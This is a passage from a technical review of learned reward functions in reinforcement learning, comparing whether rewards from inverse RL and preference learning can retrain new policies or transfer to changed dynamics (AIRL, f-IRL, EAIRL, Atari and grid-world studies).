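| Hopper | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.01 | not run |
| Walker2d | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.00 | not run |
| HalfCheetah | 0.94 | 1.02 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.19 | −0.03 |
| Ant | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.79 | 0.00 | not run |

For f-IRL and MaxEnt IRL, the retrained policies did about as well as the co-trained ones or better. The largest gain was for MaxEnt IRL on Ant, where the co-trained policies' returns varied widely between seeds (mean 3,179, standard deviation 2,721). The paper doesn't report the spread for the retrained policies, so this gain may depend on which rewards and seeds were averaged.

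The AIRL column is weak evidence on whether adversarial rewards can train new policies, because the AIRL reward had already failed before it was frozen. Ni and colleagues could not get their SAC version of AIRL to work on three of the robots despite heavy tuning, and on HalfCheetah its co-trained policy reached only 19% of the expert's return. f-MAX-RKL's co-trained policy reached 94% of the expert's return on Hopper, so retraining on that discriminator would have been a better test of whether an adversarial reward that produces good imitation can also train a new policy.

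Other differences between the two studies make it hard to tell whether the moving discriminator caused their disagreement. Ni and colleagues did not train a policy to completion in each round, as classical IRL does. They continued from the previous round's networks, ran 10 episodes and took one reward step, and the final rewards still worked. Complete policy training in every round is therefore unnecessary, at least on these robots. Their MaxEnt IRL baseline also compares average rewards on expert and learner states, much as IRL++ does, and it succeeded without a buffer of past policies, an ensemble or resets. Part of the disagreement could also come from using SAC instead of PPO, one expert trajectory instead of 100, and different simulators. Running both reward-learning methods with both reinforcement learning algorithms would help separate these explanations.

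### Wrong optimum, poor guidance or too little training

A frozen reward that fails in retraining may have the wrong optimum, with some bad behaviour earning more than the expert's. It may instead give poor guidance, so that a new policy does not find the behaviour with the highest reward. The new policy may also need more training. Further runs can help distinguish these cases.

| Further run | Wrong optimum | Poor guidance | Too little training |
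|---|---|---|---|
| Train much longer | Learned return rises, true return stays low or falls | Both returns stay flat | Both returns keep rising |
| Start from the expert's policy | The policy drifts away from the expert's behaviour as its learned return rises | The policy stays near the expert's behaviour | The policy stays near the expert's behaviour |
| Add a good shaping term | The policy still learns the wrong behaviour | The policy now learns the task | The policy learns the task sooner |
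| Compute the best policy exactly, in a small environment | The computed policy is bad | The computed policy is good | The computed policy is good |

If retraining starts from the expert's policy, the new critic has to learn the values of the expert's behaviour first, because its random initial estimates could otherwise ruin the policy.

By these criteria, the IRL++ rewards on Walker and Ant gave poor guidance. New policies learned slowly, and adding an evolved shaping term, which cannot change the optimum, improved their results. The plain IRL reward's failure is harder to classify. Its flat curves on three robots suggest that more training alone would not have helped. But the curves show only the true return, and distinguishing a wrong optimum from poor guidance would also require the expert's and the new policies' returns under the learned reward.

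*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) reports training new policies on rewards learned from preferences in a glucose-monitoring simulator. The policies were near-optimal at first but deteriorated when training continued well beyond the number of steps used in reward learning.

In the Arctic shipping study by Vaidheeswaran and colleagues, new agents trained on the linear reward learned to loiter. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues also computed routes from this reward with a planning algorithm, which has no exploration problem. The planned routes followed the right corridor and were about 77% as long as the real ones, but they never ended at the goal. Since the planner and the trained agents both failed to stop there, the fault lies in the reward's optimum rather than in the training.

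One of the study's PEMIRL rewards looks more like a case of poor guidance. With the original code and the first random seed, new agents reached 9.3% of destinations, barely more than the 8.9% reached by moving at random. Adding a shaping term raised this to 20% at the end of training, with a peak of 33%. Vaidheeswaran and colleagues conclude that the reward contained a usable signal but was badly scaled. They also found that its outputs had grown to the order of 1,000. A shaping term changes both the size of the rewards and the guidance they give, so a run with the reward rescaled but not shaped would show which mattered.

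### Results from 2025 and 2026

The newer results show that new policies can sometimes be trained successfully on adversarial rewards, but the tasks were very different from those with walking robots. In the Arctic study, new agents reached most destinations with GAIL's final discriminator and with both versions of AIRL, and success rates stayed stable throughout training with the AIRL and PEMIRL rewards. The plots compare these agents with random moves and the co-trained policy but not with an oracle, so it is unclear how many of the missed destinations were due to the reward and how many to PPO.

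The results also depended heavily on the optimiser. PPO agents trained on the frozen AIRL and PEMIRL rewards reached most destinations, but when Vaidheeswaran and colleagues used a planner to compute routes from the same rewards, the routes were 12 to 14 times the correct length. The planner's policy is partly random, which may explain some of the extra length. Even so, a reward that works with PPO may not work with another method.

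*Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests rewards in a simulated recommender system small enough to compute the best policy for each reward exactly, so neither poor exploration nor a short training run can cause a failure. With the environment unchanged, a reward from IQ-Learn, which learns action values and derives the reward from them, produced returns competitive with those of the paper's own method. It failed only when the target environment pushed the agent into states rare in the source data. The IQ-Learn reward therefore passes the retraining test in its source environment, but this setting avoids the difficulties a new robot policy faces.

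For the walking robots, *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm* (Chen, Zou and colleagues, 2025) addresses the moving reward by limiting how far it can change in each update. The paper's method, PIRO, subtracts a penalty proportional to the difference between the old and new rewards on sampled states and actions. With one expert trajectory, it reached a return of 5,967 on Ant, against the expert's 5,926. These scores measure how well PIRO imitates the expert during reward learning, not whether its final reward can train a new policy from random weights in the same environment.

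The comparison runs in that study also raise doubts about how easily others could reproduce the f-IRL result. Chen and colleagues used the same demonstrations as Ni and colleagues but standardised the batch sizes and the number of training steps across methods. f-IRL then reached 17% of the expert's return on Ant, 10% on Hopper and 4% on Walker2d, while a related method, maximum likelihood IRL, reached 91%, 91% and 87%. Chen and colleagues prove that one version of f-IRL optimises the same objective as maximum likelihood IRL when the reward depends only on the state, so the gap probably has more to do with how the methods estimate their updates, or with their settings, than with their objectives.

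## Relearning failures in rewards learned from preferences

A reward learned from comparisons between pieces of behaviour can also fail to train new policies in its original environment. In 2018, Ibarz and colleagues found large failures in three of nine Atari games. In 2023, McKinney and colleagues, who call the problem a relearning failure, looked for its causes using a simulated runner and two small grid worlds. On the runner, new policies performed worst under the settings that had produced the best policies trained alongside the reward.

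### Fitting a reward to comparisons

In preference-based reward learning, a judge chooses between two clips, σ₁ and σ₂. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for turning pairwise choices into scores, gives the probability of each choice:

P(σ₁ ≻ σ₂) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)),

where R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the reward r over the steps of each clip. With sums of 3 and 1, the judge picks the first clip 88% of the time. Training adjusts the reward network to make the judge's actual choices as probable as possible.

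Preferences between clips constrain only the total reward over each clip, so the network can assign reward to the wrong step within the clip. They also carry little information about the size of rewards. In the Atari experiments, comparing a reward of 10 with one of 11 gave the same label as comparing 10 with 100.

The clips usually come from the policy being trained alongside the reward network. In each round, the policy acts and the judge compares pairs of clips of its behaviour. The reward network then trains on all the comparisons collected so far, and the policy trains on the updated reward. The policy's skill therefore determines which behaviour the judge sees.

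### More practice between comparisons

In their half-cheetah experiments, McKinney and colleagues spread 2,000 comparisons over 50 rounds and varied the co-trained policy's total practice from 1 million to 8 million steps. With the number of comparisons fixed, a larger step budget gave the policy more practice between batches. At each budget, they repeated the full design of ten learned rewards, training five new policies on each.

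As the budget grew, the co-trained policy's true return rose and the new policies' true return fell. The paper shows these returns only in plots, as averages over the runs with 90% confidence bands.

The clips from two example runs suggest a reason. Most of the compared clips had high true rewards with 8 million steps, whereas they were spread more evenly from poor to good with 1 million. McKinney and colleagues hypothesise that the reward network overfits to the high-reward region when it is trained on so few comparisons from the transition between bad and good running, and then gives poor guidance to a policy that starts out acting randomly.

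As the cheetah improves with practice, poor behaviour could appear less often in the comparisons. To use made-up numbers, suppose it needs 800,000 steps to learn to run well and each round collects 40 comparisons.

| Budget | Practice per round | Rounds before the policy runs well | Comparisons from those rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million steps | 20,000 steps | 40 | 1,600 |
| 8 million steps | 160,000 steps | 5 | 200 |

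The early comparisons stay in the training data, whereas a GAIL discriminator loses its early learner data. But at the larger budget, the early comparisons make up only a tenth of the training data.

The explanation is plausible but untested, because the study changed the data only by changing the budget. A more direct test would be to take the comparisons from an 8-million-step run, replace some of them with comparisons of poor running, and refit the reward. If new policies then learned to run, the mix of clips would be the cause. The curves also show only the true return, so they cannot show whether the learned reward has the wrong optimum or guides training poorly.

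### Spurious rewards in an unvisited room

The second failure is easier to diagnose because the environment is small enough to solve for the best policy directly. It is a 20 × 20 grid in which a wall with a two-cell gap separates an "outside" half from an "inside" half. True rewards range from −1 to +10, and the agent earns reward by staying inside. McKinney and colleagues learned the reward from 2,500 comparisons of 30-step clips, with 20 random seeds.

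Retraining consisted of computing a near-optimal policy for the frozen reward, with a small entropy bonus. This rules out poor exploration and short training as causes of failure.

With a single reward network, some of the new policies did much better than the co-trained policies, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero. The co-trained policies typically stayed inside, so the comparisons contained little information about the outside room, and the network's outputs there were largely arbitrary. When the network assigned a higher reward to somewhere in the outside room than to anywhere inside, the best policy under the learned reward was to go there.

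McKinney and colleagues then replaced the single network with an ensemble of five. They trained each network on its own random resample of the comparisons and used the average of the networks' separately normalised outputs as the reward. All the new policies did at least as well as their co-trained counterparts. The co-trained policies' performance hardly changed, so an experimenter who looked only at them would have seen no reason to use an ensemble.

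Averaging works here because an agent seeks the highest reward anywhere, and one large error is enough to attract it. Suppose the outside room has 200 unvisited cells, and a network gives each one a random reward with mean 0 and standard deviation 5. The largest of these rewards is about 13.7 on average, above the true maximum of 10. Averaging five independent networks divides the standard deviation by √5, to about 2.2. The largest spurious reward then falls to about 6.1, below the true maximum, so the agent does better inside.

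The ensemble makes extreme predictions about the outside room less likely if its networks make different errors, but it adds no information about that room. The errors are more likely to differ in the grid world because each cell is a separate input to the network. If a cell never appears in a comparison, the weights attached to it stay at their random starting values. On a robot, all states share the same inputs, such as joint angles and speeds, so five networks could extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The half-cheetah experiments used single networks, so they do not show whether an ensemble would have helped there.

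### A grid world without the budget effect

The budget effect did not appear in a simpler grid, a 10 × 10 room where the agent started in one corner and received a reward of 10 for reaching another corner. As the co-trained policies got more practice, the new policies improved at first and then levelled off slightly above them, with no significant decline.

After 400,000 steps, the learned rewards did move further from the true reward in EPIC distance, which compares two reward functions after removing differences in shaping and scale. This change did not make the new policies worse.

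McKinney and colleagues suggest that partial failures are unlikely in small grids, because either the co-trained policy finds the best behaviour for each learned reward and a new policy does equally well, or the co-trained policy explores too little and reward learning fails completely.

The retraining method may also matter. In the grid world, they again computed the new policy directly, whereas the half-cheetah's new policies learned by trial and error. A reward with the right optimum that gives an untrained policy poor guidance would pass the grid-world test but fail on the half-cheetah. The null result is therefore compatible with their explanation for the half-cheetah, although it limits how far the budget effect generalises. Training grid-world policies by trial and error on the same frozen rewards would show whether the retraining method hid the effect.

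### Frozen rewards in Atari games

The Atari experiments that Ibarz and colleagues ran five years earlier used much richer environments. A convolutional network computed the reward from screen images with the score blacked out. In the runs with the most feedback, it learned from 6,800 labelled pairs of clips about 1.7 seconds long, and the agent also learned from recordings of a human player. A program usually labelled the pairs according to the game's score.

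The retraining test used the frozen reward from the most successful seed in each game to train a new agent from scratch for 50 million steps. Choosing the best seed should have favoured the frozen rewards, but the new agent did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained while their reward was still being updated. It did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye.

In those three games, the return under the learned reward rose sharply while the game score collapsed, a clear sign of a wrong optimum.

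The length of the clips may explain some of these loopholes. Ibarz and colleagues report that the learned reward generally matched the game score better over 1,000 steps than over 25, and that agents can exploit the reward's poor timing in some games. Suppose the network gives the reward for picking up a key a few steps early, when the agent is only near it. The agent could then collect the reward repeatedly by backing away and approaching again. Proper shaping would subtract the reward when the agent backed away, but a learned reward might not.

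Agents trained alongside the reward could find the same loopholes, but once an exploit became common, clips of it reached the judge, who marked them as worse, and the next update lowered their reward. Ibarz and colleagues observed temporary drops in score during joint training but persistent exploitation only with frozen rewards. They therefore present continued feedback as the remedy. This works while a judge is available, but it gives up the goal of a reward that can train new agents on its own.

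A good fit to existing data did not predict success. For Montezuma's Revenge, the reward learned from the program's labels closely matched the true score on the co-trained agent's behaviour, but a new agent exploited it. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that a reward with a low average error on its training data can still produce a policy with a much lower true return than the best policy, mainly because training the policy changes which states it visits.

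For example, suppose one state makes up 0.1% of the data and the learned reward is too high by 10 there. This adds only 0.01 to the average error, but a policy that stays in that state collects the extra 10 at every step. The result concerns the worst case. The researchers' LessWrong post about the work, *The perils of optimizing learned reward functions*, leaves open how many of the errors seen in practice this result explains.

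The two retraining studies used programs as judges, which removes another source of failure, human judgement. When Ibarz and colleagues used human judges, 5–10% of the labels were wrong. The judges also applied their own standards in Montezuma's Revenge, penalising deaths, which the game score ignores, and the agent became passive.

### Follow-ups from 2025 and 2026

The most direct follow-up, *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, starts from a flawed hand-written reward and learns a correction from preferences. In each round, a simulated judge compares the behaviour of the policy trained on the current reward with that of a fixed reference policy. The method favours lowering the reward of the rejected behaviour over raising that of the preferred one, which should make spurious high rewards less likely.

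New policies trained on the repaired rewards were near-optimal in all three simulators tested (motorway traffic, insulin dosing and pandemic lockdowns). Longer training worsened the results in the insulin task, did no harm in the traffic task and improved the results in the pandemic task. The paper recommends keeping to the original number of steps, but that limit was necessary only in the insulin task.

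The repair method worked about as well with a randomly initialised reference policy as with a sensible one. The paper concludes that the reference policy must cover enough states and actions but does not have to perform well. This fits McKinney and colleagues' explanation, because comparisons with a random policy keep poor behaviour in the data even as the other policy improves. The result does not prove that explanation, because the retraining test used three seeds and did not include rewards learned from scratch.

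*MAPL* (2026), a method for legged robots, passed the retraining test more convincingly. The researchers learned rewards from 500 pairs of trajectories judged by the language model GPT-5-mini, then trained five randomly initialised policies in simulation for each method. On every terrain, the policies trained on MAPL's rewards followed speed commands about as well as policies trained on carefully tuned expert rewards, and on some terrains better. Rewards from LAPP, an earlier preference-based method, did not produce useful policies on their own. Both methods used the same number of comparisons, so the design of the reward model can decide whether retraining works.

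Other recent successes come from offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from a fixed set of recordings without acting in the environment. *PrefMoE* (2026) reports that, on one dataset from a two-legged walker, a preference-based reward produced better policies than the true reward. *Similarity as Reward Alignment* (2025) uses preferences about a one-legged hopper to compute rewards for the walker, by matching the hopper's leg to both of the walker's legs. The resulting policies scored only a few points below those trained with preferences about the walker. But offline algorithms generally keep a policy close to the recorded behaviour, so it is unlikely to reach the kind of unvisited states that made retraining fail in the two-room grid. These results are therefore weak evidence that the rewards could train a new policy by trial and error.

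Researchers in robot manipulation have begun to treat the lack of failures in training data as a central problem for general-purpose reward models, which score videos of a robot against a written instruction. Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three such models with human rankings of real robot attempts. The models ordered 72–77% of pairs correctly on simple pick-and-place tasks but only 52–62% on tool use, where guessing would give 50%. They gave high rewards to attempts that people would reject, such as one where a robot lifted a lid as instructed but knocked it into a bowl. Tian and colleagues attribute these errors to training data that consist mostly of successes. Showing one of the models videos of real failures improved its agreement with people.

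In *Robometer*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) included failed attempts in a training set of more than a million trajectories because a robot learning by trial and error will produce failures that expert recordings lack. Their model learned partly from comparisons between successful and failed attempts, and adding more poor attempts made it better at telling the two apart.

### Comparisons and demonstrations

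Rewards learned from demonstrations have the same coverage problem. Sapora and colleagues average five discriminators to address the same spurious rewards that the ensemble addresses in the two-room grid.

Rewards learned from preferences have a fixed training target, unlike the discriminator in adversarial imitation. A judge's choice between two clips stays the same as the policy improves, so the reward does not flatten into a constant when training succeeds. These rewards still failed in retraining. Replacing GAIL's discriminator with a more stable reward therefore removes one cause of failure but does not fill the gaps in the data.

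The budget result is harder to apply to demonstrations. Extra policy training hurt the half-cheetah rewards, whereas classical MaxEnt IRL trains a policy to completion in every round. This difference may depend on whether each round starts from random weights and so repeats the mistakes of an untrained policy. Resetting the co-trained policy between batches of comparisons would test whether the remedy that helped most in Sapora and colleagues' experiments also works for preferences.

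An experimenter who suspects a gap in preference data can also collect more comparisons to fill it, including comparisons between two bad clips. Demonstrations of good behaviour can show that walking is better than falling, but not that a stumble is better than a fall.

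## The first transfer tests: a moved wall and a disabled ant

Most of the failures described so far happened with the dynamics unchanged. Fu, Luo and Levine also changed the dynamics in the paper that introduced AIRL, posted in 2017 and published in 2018. IRL is usually evaluated by optimising a learned reward in its own training environment, which they compare on their project page to "testing on your training set". They wanted rewards that would still work after a move from a laboratory to a home, for example. Their tests were much simpler and used small random problems, a maze with a moved wall, and a simulated four-legged robot with two disabled legs.

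### What the theory predicted

Fu and colleagues call a learned reward "disentangled" from a set of dynamics if it has the same optimal policy as the true reward under all of them. They assume the true reward depends only on the state and prove that a learned state-only reward is disentangled from all dynamics if it reproduces the optimal policy in the source environment. Under the same assumption, they also prove that any reward disentangled from all dynamics must be state-only.

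The guarantee for state-only rewards requires a chain of links to connect every pair of states in the source environment, where two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step. Otherwise a state-only reward could contain different amounts of shaping in separate parts of the environment.

To show how an action-dependent reward can fail, the paper uses a world with three states. From S, action a leads to A and action b leads to B, and both A and B lead only back to S. Returning from A gives a true reward of +1 and returning from B gives −1, so the best policy is to keep choosing a. Shaping can move these rewards one step earlier, so that choosing a in S gives +1, choosing b gives −1, and the return trips give nothing. This doesn't change the best policy. But if the experimenter then swaps the two actions, so that a leads to B, an agent trained on the shaped reward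 still chooses a and gets a true reward of −1 on every loop. The frozen advantages lead the agent to the worst available behaviour here, whereas in the blocked corridor they only left it stuck at a wall.

### Random tabular problems

The simplest experiment used problems with 16 states, 4 actions and randomly drawn transition probabilities. Any action in state 0 gave a reward of 1, and the agent always started in state 1. Fu and colleagues stored the learned functions as tables instead of neural networks. They computed policies by soft value iteration, a planning method that includes the entropy bonus, so bad exploration could not cause a poor result.

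They learned one reward that depended only on the state and another that also depended on the action. After they removed a constant offset, the state-only reward matched the true one. The state-action reward matched a shaped advantage function, as the theory predicts.

Fu and colleagues then drew new transition probabilities and computed the best policy for each frozen reward. The state-only reward produced an optimal policy, but the state-action reward produced one only marginally better than choosing actions uniformly at random.

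That near-random score is expected, because the state-action reward leads the agent to repeat the old expert's choices, which have no connection with where the actions lead after a fresh random draw. Averaged over many draws, the agent would spend about one step in 16 in state 0, the same as an agent that acts at random. The damage an action-dependent reward does therefore depends on how the new dynamics relate to the old ones. Swapping two actions can do more damage than redrawing all the dynamics, because it makes the old expert's good choices bad rather than just irrelevant.

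This experiment suits a state-only reward very well because the true reward depends only on the state, and random transitions are unlikely to leave any part of the problem unreachable. The result is good evidence that shaping alone can ruin transfer and that the state-only form can prevent this. The experiment does not test whether a reward extrapolates sensibly to new states, because the target has the same 16 states as the source.

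### The maze with a moved wall

In the maze, the agent controls a point mass, a small object that moves in two dimensions, and must move it to a goal on the other side of a wall. The only way round the wall is on the left in the source maze and on the right in the target maze, while the goal stays in the same place. Gleave and colleagues note that a policy from the source maze runs straight into the wall in the target maze, so the agent has to find a new route.

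The maze adds a difficulty that the tabular problems lacked, because the new gap is where the wall used to be and no agent could have entered it while the algorithm was learning the reward. Like cell R in the corridor, the gap gets whatever value the learned function happens to give it.

The form of g may have helped here. Fu and colleagues used a linear function for g and a small neural network for the shaping term h. A linear function cannot dip in just one unvisited spot. If its inputs are the agent's coordinates, it slopes evenly across the whole maze, so a slope learned on the left continues on the right. Fu and colleagues plotted the learned reward, found little shaping in it, and gave this as the reason it transfers well. But a reward without shaping can still have bad values in places the learner never saw. Repeating the test with a neural network for g would show how much of the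 success came from separating the reward from the shaping and how much from the linear g.

### The ant with two disabled legs

The second robotics-style task changes the agent's body. The agent is an "ant", a simulated four-legged robot that has to run forwards. For the target environment, Fu and colleagues disabled and shrank its two front legs.

Arnob (2020) explains in *Off-Policy Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the ant's joints are disabled by lowering their gear ratio, which converts the policy's command into a torque. The ratio is 150 for working joints and 1 for disabled ones, so the same command produces 1/150 of the torque in a disabled joint. The ant still has the same joints and accepts the same commands, so an old policy can run on the new body without modification.

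The original ant moves sideways, which does not work well with only the hind legs working, so the disabled ant has to turn before it can crawl. In the paper, it then faces forwards and crawls with its hind legs, while on the project page it is described as turning around and crawling backwards. Either way, copying the expert's leg movements would not be enough.

The two papers also describe the new body differently. Fu and colleagues call the back legs unmodified, but Arnob writes that they became larger and suggests that these proportions may have made it easier to learn to walk again. That would help both the oracle and the retrained policy, so comparing them partly corrects for it. But the result would still be less informative about other injuries, such as losing one front leg and one back leg.

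### The results

Fu and colleagues trained every new policy with TRPO and reported means over five runs. Besides AIRL, they tested GAN-GCL, an adversarial IRL method that had only been proposed in theory. Its discriminator has nearly the same form as AIRL's but classifies whole trajectories instead of single steps. They used GAIL to train the transferred policy.

The table gives all the returns. The last two columns give the normalised score with policy transfer as the baseline.

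| Method | Maze return | Ant return | Maze score | Ant score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAN-GCL, state-action reward | −40.2 | −44.8 | −0.48 | 0.04 |
| GAN-GCL, state-only reward | −41.8 | −43.4 | −0.55 | 0.04 |
| AIRL, state-action reward | −31.2 | −41.4 | −0.06 | 0.05 |
| AIRL, state-only reward | −8.82 | 130.3 | 0.98 | 0.51 |
| GAIL, policy transfer | −29.9 | −58.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Oracle | −8.45 | 315.5 | 1 | 1 |

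In the maze, for example, state-only AIRL scores (−8.82 + 29.9)/(−8.45 + 29.9) = 21.08/21.45, or about 0.98. On the ant, it scores (130.3 + 58.8)/(315.5 + 58.8) = 189.1/374.3, or about 0.51.

State-only AIRL is the only method whose learned reward worked on either task. Its comparison with state-action AIRL is the most informative in the table, because both agents trained from scratch in the target environment on rewards learned by the same method. Letting the reward depend on the action as well as the state lowered the score by 22 points in the maze and 172 on the ant.

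The state-action policy's return in the maze is also close to the transferred GAIL policy's, −31.2 against −29.9. We would expect this if the frozen reward had stored the expert's advantages. Fu and colleagues describe the failures in the same way, as agents drawn to the old path, which the wall now blocks.

GAN-GCL's rows show little about transfer, because the method did badly even in unchanged environments. On the standard ant, its policy had a return of 460.6, compared with 1,537.9 for the expert. Its failure with state-only rewards is therefore not evidence against using them. Fu and colleagues accept that GAN-GCL might be able to learn disentangled rewards in principle.

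### How near to optimal?

The paper introduces these experiments with the claim that AIRL's state-only rewards "still produce optimal or near-optimal behavior" after the dynamics change. The behaviour was optimal in the tabular problems. The claim also seems fair for the maze, where the retrained policy scored only 0.37 points below the oracle and, according to the main text, reached the goal consistently.

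Fu and colleagues give no standard deviations, so the reader cannot tell from their table whether the 0.37 gap is real. Qureshi, Yip and Boots (2018), in *Adversarial Imitation via Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reran the task with five seeds and found standard deviations of 0.50 for state-only AIRL and 0.29 for the expert. If the original runs varied about as much, a gap of 0.37 between two five-run averages could easily be due to chance.

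"Near-optimal" is too strong for the ant result. The retrained policy had 41% of the oracle's return, and part of its score of 0.51 may have been easy to gain. The transferred policy failed to move forwards and had a negative return, probably because it was penalised for its movements. If staying still gives a return of about zero, it would score 58.8/374.3, or 0.16. When discussing the ant itself, Fu and colleagues make the narrower claim that the learned reward encourages it to move forwards with a modified gait, which the result supports well.

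The oracle may also be a low standard. Arnob trained policies on the true reward using SAC instead of TRPO, and they averaged 1,089 on the disabled ant and about −7.3 in the maze. If episodes are equally long in the two studies, the ant oracle's 315.5 was far below the best score possible with the disabled ant.

### Why the ant fell short

Qureshi and colleagues attribute the ant's shortfall to a missing torque penalty. The true reward for walking discourages large torques, which a state-only reward cannot do. In their rerun, the retrained ant moved aggressively and sometimes flipped over after a few steps, and they describe it as reaching only halfway to the expert's score.

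This is a good explanation for part of the gap, and it also means the ant task violates the theory's assumption that the true reward depends only on the state. But the total return doesn't show how much of the gap comes from torque. A policy could lose 185 points by moving as far as the oracle but using more torque, or by using little torque but not moving as far. Reporting forward progress and torque penalties separately would distinguish these cases.

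The reward may also have favoured the wrong posture. The original expert ran sideways, so its recordings always paired forward movement with a sideways body. Since orientation is part of the state, a state-only reward can favour that posture, and it would then penalise the turn that the disabled ant has to make. The new policies did turn, so any such preference was too weak to prevent it, though it could have slowed learning or led to a compromise between the two gaits. Since g was linear, inspecting its weights on orientation and forward speed would test this directly.

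Some of the loss may have been present before anyone changed the body. A version of the paper's imitation results includes policies that Fu and colleagues trained alongside state-only rewards in unchanged environments:

| Robot | Random policy | AIRL, state-only | AIRL, state-action | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ant | −108.1 | 1,089.3 | 1,238.6 | 1,537.9 |
| Half-cheetah | −988.4 | 891.9 | 1,839.8 | 1,811.2 |

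On a scale where the random policy scores 0 and the expert scores 1, state-only AIRL scores 0.73 on the standard ant and 0.67 on the half-cheetah, while the state-action version scores 0.82 and 1.01. Restricting the reward to the state made imitation worse on both robots, especially the half-cheetah. These scores come from policies trained alongside the reward, not retrained on it afterward, but they still make it unreasonable to blame the whole shortfall on the disabled legs.

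The state-action reward is better for only copying an expert, so Fu and colleagues used it for their main imitation results. An experimenter who chose a reward by its imitation scores in the source environment would therefore have favoured the version that failed both transfer tests.

### Missing comparisons

The paper concludes that AIRL outperforms GAIL "by a wide margin" on tasks that require transfer. But only the AIRL agents received new training in the target environment, so the gap combines the benefit of the learned reward with that of training on the new body or in the new maze.

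A like-for-like test would freeze GAIL's discriminator and train a new policy on its output. Fu and colleagues had a theoretical reason to leave this out, because a perfectly trained discriminator gives a constant output, but the Arctic study shows that a discriminator trained in practice can still guide new policies. GAIL's discriminator might well have failed with a moved wall, because it takes the action as an input and can store the old route, but the experiment did not test this.

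The GAIL policy is still useful as a check on the tasks. Fu and colleagues report that it was near-optimal on the unmodified ant. Its return of −58.8 on the disabled ant therefore shows that the new body required different behaviour, and that a retrained policy could not have succeeded just by rediscovering the old gait.

The table also has no results for retraining in the source environment, so it doesn't show whether the state-action rewards failed because they depended on the old dynamics or because they could not train a new policy in any environment.

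In the maze, the similar returns of the state-action agent and the transferred policy do not by themselves show that the change in dynamics caused the agent's failure. When Gleave and colleagues trained new policies on a state-action AIRL reward with the wall in its original place, the average return was −30.7, almost the same as the −31.2 that Fu and colleagues reported after moving the wall. An agent in this maze can therefore score near −31 without any change in dynamics. The description of agents heading for the blocked path is better evidence than the score, because this is the particular mistake that a shaped reward should cause. On the ant, Fu and colleagues report only that the alternatives failed to move forwards, which the change in dynamics may or may not have caused.

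The tabular experiment gives the clearest support for the shaping explanation. Fu and colleagues could inspect the whole state-action reward and see that it was a shaped advantage function. They also used planning, so a failure to explore could not explain the result.

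## Later studies on the moved wall and the disabled ant

Other groups soon reused the two tasks that Fu and colleagues had introduced. On the ant, the best later methods reached 81% and 85% of the oracle's return, compared with 41% in the original test. In the maze, the later methods finished further from their oracles than the original method did. Each method is compared with the oracle from its own study because raw returns differ too much between studies to compare directly. AIRL, the method that later studies were trying to beat, also proved hard to reproduce.

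### A transferable reward that depends on the action

In theory, only a state-only reward is safe under all dynamics, but such a reward cannot include the ant's penalty on large torques. Qureshi and colleagues therefore looked for a reward that depends on the action and still transfers. Their method, EAIRL, adds "empowerment" to AIRL. The empowerment of a state is the largest possible mutual information between the agent's action and the next state:

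Φ(s) = max I(a; s′ | s).

Empowerment measures how much the agent's choice of action affects what happens next. If every action has the same result, it is 0. If four actions lead with certainty to four different states, it is log 4, or about 1.39.

EAIRL repeats five steps:

1. The policy acts in the source environment, and the algorithm records the transitions.
2. An inverse model learns to guess each action from the states before and after it. Good guesses are possible only where different actions have different results.
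3. The algorithm fits Φ to the outputs of the inverse model and the policy.
4. A discriminator of AIRL's form, with f = r(s, a) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), learns to separate the expert's data from the policy's. This step changes only r.
5. The policy trains on the discriminator's reward and on a second term that favours states with high empowerment.

The formula for f looks like AIRL's, but AIRL trains its shaping term h to absorb the shaping, whereas EAIRL trains Φ to measure empowerment. If the discriminator reaches its optimum and the dynamics are deterministic, f equals the expert's advantage. Solving for r then gives

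r(s, a) = r_true(s, a) + γ[V(s′) − Φ(s′)] − [V(s) − Φ(s)].

The learned reward therefore still contains a shaping term, with V − Φ as the potential. If empowerment were the same in every state, r would be the advantage plus a constant, which is the kind of reward that failed in the blocked corridor.

EAIRL's learned reward transferred well in the experiments. Qureshi and colleagues reran both versions of AIRL with five seeds and used TRPO for the oracle. They describe the retraining only as standard reinforcement learning. On the disabled ant, new policies had an average return of 348.4 with EAIRL's reward, 175.5 with state-only AIRL's and 46.1 with state-action AIRL's, compared with 432.7 for the oracle. EAIRL also did best of the three in the maze, though by a smaller margin.

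State-action AIRL can also represent a torque penalty, but it did worst on both tasks, so that ability is not enough and the empowerment term must have made a difference. Qureshi and colleagues argue that this term keeps the policy from overfitting to the demonstrations. This would also explain why the derivation above fails to predict the result, since a policy with a second objective may never match the expert closely enough for r to become a shaped advantage.

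The paper's settings fit this explanation, since the empowerment term had a weight of 1.0 for learning a transferable reward and only 0.001 for imitation. Running the transfer test with the smaller weight would check the explanation. Because the settings differed, the EAIRL rewards that transferred also came from different runs than the EAIRL policies that imitated the expert about as well as GAIL's.

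AIRL's success in the maze probably did not depend on its linear reward function. In their rerun, Qureshi and colleagues appear to have used a small neural network instead, with two layers of 32 units. State-only AIRL still beat the state-action version by 11 points in the maze.

### Copied scores for the ant

Ni and colleagues tested f-IRL on the disabled ant but not in the maze. Because f-IRL learns a state-only reward, it needs no separate shaping network. They trained an expert with SAC on the healthy ant, using Fu and colleagues' environment code, and learned rewards from recordings of the expert with f-IRL and MaxEnt IRL. (The number of recordings is 16 in one appendix and 32 in another.) They then trained new policies with SAC on the disabled ant, which learned to crawl forward using its two disabled legs as supports.

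| Method | Return on the disabled ant | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|
| GAIL, policy transfer | −29.9 | Copied, from the wrong column |
| AIRL | 130.3 | Copied |
| MaxEnt IRL | 145.5 | New run |
| f-IRL | 141.1 | New run |
| Ground-truth reward | 315.5 | Copied |

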